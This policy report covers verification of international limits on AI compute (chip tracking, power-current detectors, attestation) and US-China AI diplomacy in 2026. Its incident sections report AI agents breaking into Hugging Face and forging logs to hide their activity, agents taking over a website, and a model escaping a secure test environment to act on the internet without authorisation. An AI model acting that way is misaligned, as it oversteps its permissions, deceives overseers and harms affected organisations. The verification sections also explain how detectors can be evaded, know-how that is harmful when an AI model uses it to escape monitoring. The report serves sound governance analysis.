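Because AI has civilian value, limits on it are expensive as well as hard to check. The 1963 nuclear test ban, by contrast, cost the civilian economy almost nothing. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made limits on armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic loss might have been too great. The AI equivalent is to switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. Barnett considers this a last resort because it would also stop people from using existing AI.

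### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that shows what thorough verification would involve. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, so its limits are much stricter than pacing would require. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and each could make its own checks on the other.

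The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 needed, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored site.

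At the top speed given in the draft, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After one year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in eight months, and after two years, in less than three months. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable, and allows only approved techniques in monitored training runs.

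Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Verification might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Because the chips would still exist, a country that abandoned the treaty might be able to resume training quickly. Scher and colleagues still think a race would be more dangerous, but acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

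### Finding the chips

Chip accounting would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. This is feasible because so few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the factories' records showed more chips than the monitored sites contained, inspectors would know that some were missing.

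Chips already sold are much harder to account for. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest is traceable too, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. A government could buy smuggled chips, build a stockpile before the treaty began or, as Barnett warns, refuse to open its military data centres.

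Satellites could find some of the missing chips. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 of the chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records can help if the utility shares them, but cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power around the clock.

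These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but how much better is unknown.

How much this matters depends on the compute limit. At top speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, so monitoring from a distance could not enforce it. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same chips would take more than three years to reach. A treaty that limited only the largest training runs would be far easier to verify, but it would allow much more capable models.

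### Checking what the chips are doing

Once a data centre is under monitoring, inspectors could live nearby and install cameras. America's nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. But nobody can tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, and an operator could disguise forbidden training as permitted work.

Electrical measurements may reveal forbidden AI training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil to record 23.4 hours of the current drawn by GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI computing. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods of forbidden training, even when he disguised the training in five different ways.

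The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might instead look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run would probably cause. A more serious weakness is that the detector has to learn from an honest recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the recording is being made, the detector can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

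Attestation means providing evidence that a training run was what its owner declared. The developer saves intermediate results and gives the other side hashes of them, like those Anthropic published for its secret reports on software flaws. Inspectors then repeat the calculations for some randomly chosen steps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a commercial version for customers who pay another company to train a model. A secure processor recomputes only the part the customer selects, so little secure computing is needed. If 1% of the steps were falsified, repeating 300 steps chosen at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false step.

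Attestation does not reveal undeclared runs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a device that records fingerprints of all the data moving through a site's network but not the data itself. Inspectors could use the fingerprints to look for activity that did not match the declared work, but the device would not help at a secret site. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and the people who drafted the treaty work, warns in its *Summary* (2026) that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state.

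Even a reliable check for training would not catch a company that stopped training large models and used its best unreleased one to do AI research. This research might look the same on a power meter as answering customers' questions. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware company that builds verification tools, suggests also checking that the chips are running a specific model that has passed agreed tests.

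### Interviews and whistleblowers

Research on algorithms may leave almost no physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that about half of the innovations had taken less computing power than 8 H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

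People may be easier to watch than chips. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so inspectors could interview many of them and ask why others had disappeared from public work. He also suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. An American programme for reporting financial fraud gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

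The Soviet and Iraqi governments each hid a biological weapons programme for years before a well-placed person defected, which shows both the value of informants and the danger of relying on them. A state could also coach its researchers or tell each of them very little. AI systems that do research themselves make the problem worse because they are easy to copy and will not defect. However, Scher notes that intensive surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

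### What was ready in 2026

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware-based methods in April. The table shows four of them.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Ready | They leave out privately run data centres |
| Measuring a site's power use | Ready for rough detection | Other heavy computing can look similar |
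| Software that recognises training from chip and network activity | Ready where operators cooperate | Little testing against deliberate evasion |
| Tamper-resistant counters built into chips | Needs research | No working prototype |

Ansari found that the methods most needed for a treaty were the least mature. Kimpson's experiment in November began to address the lack of tests against evasion. However, a laboratory test is much easier than monitoring a hostile government's data centre. Other teams have started pilots. Amodo is building a system to repeat calculations from a rack of Nvidia chips, and the startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools and publishes the failures.

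IFP, an American think tank, reported in 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side of verification, even on an optimistic count. Until better tools exist, it expects a reliable international agreement to require large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, so "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

### Is AI in a "dead zone"?

Jane Vaynman later took a more pessimistic view of AI in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), written with Tristan Volpe. They examined 24 military technologies and asked how easily outsiders could tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and economies used each one. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both problems fall into what they call a "dead zone", where agreements almost never emerged. They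 put AI there and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges".

The draft treaty avoids part of this objection by applying the same limit to all large training runs. An inspector who finds a run above 10²⁴ FLOP does not have to decide whether it is for a hospital or an army. But this works only because the treaty also gives up the civilian benefits of larger models. A narrower rule that allowed medical research and banned weapons research would face the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which is more optimistic about monitoring data centres, also predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons.

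Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they build. A ban on cyberattacks against hospitals, for example, would require no access to a rival's data centres. But the victim can respond only after the damage is done. That might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but not for an irreversible loss of control.

### Preparing before an alarm

A demonstration can change a government's mind in days, but Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began only after a demonstration, the counters would not be widespread enough for at least five and a half years. Devices added to existing data centres could be ready sooner, but they would still need testing against skilled opponents.

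Delay also makes verification harder. As algorithms improve, inspectors have to look for smaller amounts of computing power, and every chip sold before a treaty begins is another one to find. Barnett thinks governments may not recognise the point at which restraint becomes impossible until they have passed it. He and the drafters of the proposed treaty want limits on AI, so they have reason to stress urgency, but the timetable for chip development does not depend on whether they are right about the danger.

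IFP recommends preparing even though the need for pacing is uncertain. It proposes building a verifiable data centre and holding contests in which teams sign mock agreements, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. American and Chinese researchers could do some of this work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes verification as one of the more suitable areas for such cooperation and cites the nuclear measurements of 1988 as a precedent.

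The tools would not have to be perfect, because Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing can survive some delay in detecting a breach. If an alarm came tomorrow, frightened governments could still agree to switch off their largest data centres and let inspectors confirm it, but they would probably not tolerate losing them for long. With tested tools, they could keep using existing models and limit only the development of new ones.

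## What the United States and China did after the AI alarms of 2026

In the eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, President Trump and President Xi met three times. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither agreed to slow AI development, and in November the United States tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Optimists and pessimists can both cite this record, so it matters which steps the alarms caused.

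### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The two governments had little to build on. Their only previous official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The delegations were also poorly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

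The Geneva talks led to the commitment on nuclear weapons described earlier. Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but the administration did not seem very interested.

Mythos changed this within weeks. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led the two sides to quietly discuss an emergency channel for AI. A meeting with the heads of America's largest banks about the banks' vulnerabilities had shaken the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who advised colleagues that the government should review new models before their release. Chinese experts had less information about the model, and Semafor noted a report that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to it.

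On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at first, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces interviews in which Trump and Bessent more or less confirmed it. Trump said it was "a little hard" to set guardrails while the two countries were competing. Bessent wanted to agree on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Both governments can easily support that aim, because criminals and terrorists threaten both and neither has to limit its own programme.

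Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. The talks took about eighteen weeks to begin.

### The summer's incidents

In July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and forged logs to hide their activity. Laurie Chen (2026) reports in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that OpenAI and outside researchers described the attack in late August. Earlier, in the spring, OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Mythos had shown what people might do with a powerful model, but these agents did things nobody had asked them to do.

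People inside the industry were already asking for a slowdown. A July letter from AI company staff was part of a campaign for what employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other American companies called "pacing the frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei took up the phrase in "We Must Pace the Frontier", the essay described earlier. He also wrote in it that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Chinese readers who already suspected that a slowdown was meant to keep America ahead could cite this as evidence.

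The two governments did much less than the staff and Amodei wanted. In June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of advanced models before release, but by early September his administration had not published the criteria. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defences and keep it in the lead. The administration also imposed strict limits on the release of another Anthropic model, Fable, but quickly lifted them.

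China's cyberspace regulator warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks" at about the time the Hugging Face findings came out. But within days, China had also joined the United States in signing the Carolina Principles, an agreement among G20 countries that discourages rules written specifically for AI.

### The Washington summit

Laurie Chen's sources said Washington wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. It had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to help prevent such attacks. It also worried that China would build a model as capable as Mythos, and planned to complain about Chinese companies distilling American models. Chinese officials repeatedly stressed the importance of the talks and hoped to present them as a major result of the coming summit.

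On 8 September three American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the charge groundless. The talks went ahead in New York on 20 September between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. Bessent said afterwards that the two sides now had a dialogue and might meet again in two months. He had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, and placed them within wider consultations on trade.

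Two days later Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. He promised to "encourage it, not rein it in" (Prescott, 2026, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*). Trump then welcomed Xi to Washington and invited the heads of leading AI companies to the state dinner. After meeting Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, reported "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

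News broke that week that OpenAI had paused, at least temporarily, the training of its most capable models after one of them broke out of a secure test environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet. Other OpenAI agents had interacted in unexpected ways with American government websites, including that of the financial regulator. The two presidents made no commitment to slow AI development.

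Both governments issued statements on 26 September. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and would have a "communication channel" for incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the Chinese statement also promised a dialogue in November and a way to communicate about AI incidents, but describes the statement as light on details.

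The two statements agree on substance, and neither, as reported, mentions a limit on AI development. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Two months later, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit used that term only when reporting Trump's remarks and used "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's.

Nobody had explained how the channel would work. The fact sheet did not define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) said it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Prescott thought the channel might be no more than an understanding that Bessent and He would answer each other's calls. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

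### The Shenzhen summit

In a speech before leaving for China in November, Bessent said that the next meeting would advance the new dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan contained no commitment to slow development.

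Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions or the incident channel.

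| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on best practices and on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, next due by November, and a channel for incidents | A way to communicate about incidents, and a dialogue in November |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Both countries should coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control |

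It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the dialogue as upcoming. Neither the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session or an exchange of testing methods. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but neither of the other two accounts uses the phrase "minimum guardrails". The presidents did discuss AI, and both governments may have accepted that as the promised dialogue.

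### Does any of this limit AI?

The incident channel could prevent a war, although, like the 1963 hotline, it limits nothing and so is not a restraint agreement. Xiao Qian warned in May that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might assume that the US government had sent them. An early call from Washington could give the officials a reason to wait. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a system requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. But the officials who took the call would have to trust Washington enough to believe that it was not a cover story.

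Washington would also have to know about the incident before it could call. Laurie Chen writes that the Hugging Face case underlined the risk that swarms of agents could act for months without any human noticing. The company that built the agents would usually be the first to find out, and Lim and Kok consider the plan's omission of private companies a weakness. A call could also go unanswered. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

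The agreement on military decisions comes closer to restraint, because it would limit how both countries use AI. The extent of the limit depends on which of Bessent's descriptions is accurate. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would cover a drone choosing its target. He then said that no major military operation should start without a human involved, which would allow a drone to choose its own target once a general had ordered the operation. Few governments would want to let software start a war, so they would give up almost nothing by accepting the second version.

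Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement. He is probably right, since the agreement does not require either country to build less. It would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* called the only concrete understanding the United States and China had reached on AI. But Bessent mentioned no way to verify compliance, and the Chinese account contains only the general principle.

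### Signs of racing

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new licensing rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. The rule resembles the throttling that Goldstein and Salib proposed, but they paired it with an offer to lift the restrictions if China agreed to slow down, and Bessent described no such offer.

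American chip policy had moved in both directions that year. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that Washington had loosened controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, as part of a wider easing of tension. In November the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to develop their own.

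American officials insisted throughout the year that the United States had to stay ahead in AI. In June Bessent said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen he argued that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. By that reasoning, each new demonstration that AI is dangerous gives the United States another reason to develop it faster.

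Money was part of the competition too. Trump told Fox News in May that America was ahead because he had allowed AI companies to build their own power plants. Investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. Chinese companies would struggle to match American spending even if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

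Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese laboratories thought they might never catch up. In the models described earlier, a laggard may leave the race when the gap looks too wide to close. Chinese companies nevertheless kept trying to catch up. By September several had released products they described as similar to Mythos, though some may have made the comparison mainly to attract customers.

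Chinese commentators objected more to limits that would keep China behind than to limits in general. Some saw the slowdown debate as an attempt to contain China. In late August a blog linked to Chinese state media criticised Anthropic and insisted that any limits should apply equally to both countries' models. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, supported exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but said that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". A chip rule that applied only to China was unlikely to convince people with this view that Washington wanted an equal bargain.

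### What the alarms caused

Parts of the cooperation had causes older than Mythos. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for new official talks on AI in January, and the former diplomat Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February. The two governments had also been easing their confrontation for six months before the Beijing summit. At the 2026 summits they set up a board to discuss trade and agreed to improve communication between their armed forces, and both steps can be explained without the AI alarms. According to Geopolitechs, China valued AI talks in 2024 largely as a way to stabilise the whole relationship. Better relations alone might therefore have led to a dialogue on AI.

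Mythos is still the best explanation for the US government's change of mind. The government had shown little interest in AI talks but began to pursue them within about five weeks of the announcement, and its officials gave Mythos as the reason. The evidence about China's motives is weaker. The foreign ministry did not explain its decision in May, but a prominent think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, cited Mythos that month as a sign of how fast the risks were growing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also reports that high-level concern rose in both countries after the model appeared.

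The United States and China agreed to talk two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have caused the agreement. The idea of an emergency channel also predated the attack. The incidents may have made the channel seem more urgent and shaped its purpose, since by September the American proposal was specifically about notifying the other side of incidents. Xiao Qian cited the growing number of incidents when she urged both governments that month to move quickly. In his published remarks on the channel, Bessent referred to serious incidents in general but did not name one.

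The deliberate announcement of Mythos seems to have moved the two governments more than the accidents did. This counts against the view that accidents are more persuasive because nobody stages them. One reason may be that Mythos threatened banks and government databases everywhere, while the July attack hit a single company. Mythos also came first. Once the governments had agreed to talk, the next step would have been to accept limits, which is much harder.

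The accidents also involved American systems, so Chinese officials could blame American carelessness. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, told Laurie Chen that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models strictly enough. This concern could lead Beijing to ask for tighter American rules without considering any for itself.

It is just as hard to attribute the chip rule to the alarms, because the United States had restricted chip sales to China for years and the rule closed a gap in those restrictions. Anger over distillation, which Washington was complaining about in April, may also have contributed. The Chinese products modelled on Mythos are better evidence that a demonstration encouraged racing, because their makers themselves compared them to Mythos.

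### A beginning, or very little

Optimists compared the year's diplomacy with the two years of silence before it. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, considered the September talks a success because both sides had agreed to continue them, and expected substance only once the two sides trusted each other. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the attention to working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability last.

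Prescott wrote that if a more harmful incident came before any meaningful restraint, people would remember the Washington summit as a "fatal blunder". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the notification system would be easy to achieve but would do little to reduce competition. He and George Chen could both be right, since a channel can be worth having even if it doesn't reduce competition.

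Some Americans also value the talks for what they could reveal about China. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said that they would help Washington see where China was going with AI, and that without them America would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Senator Richard Blumenthal worried that China would use a channel to steal intellectual property. If officials on both sides think this way, they will be reluctant to use the channel for its purpose, which is to report incidents that reveal a weakness.

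The arrangement also depends heavily on the relationship between Trump and Xi and on contacts between Bessent and He. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The Geneva dialogue lapsed after the change of president in Washington, so Xi has little reason to assume that the next president will keep the new one.
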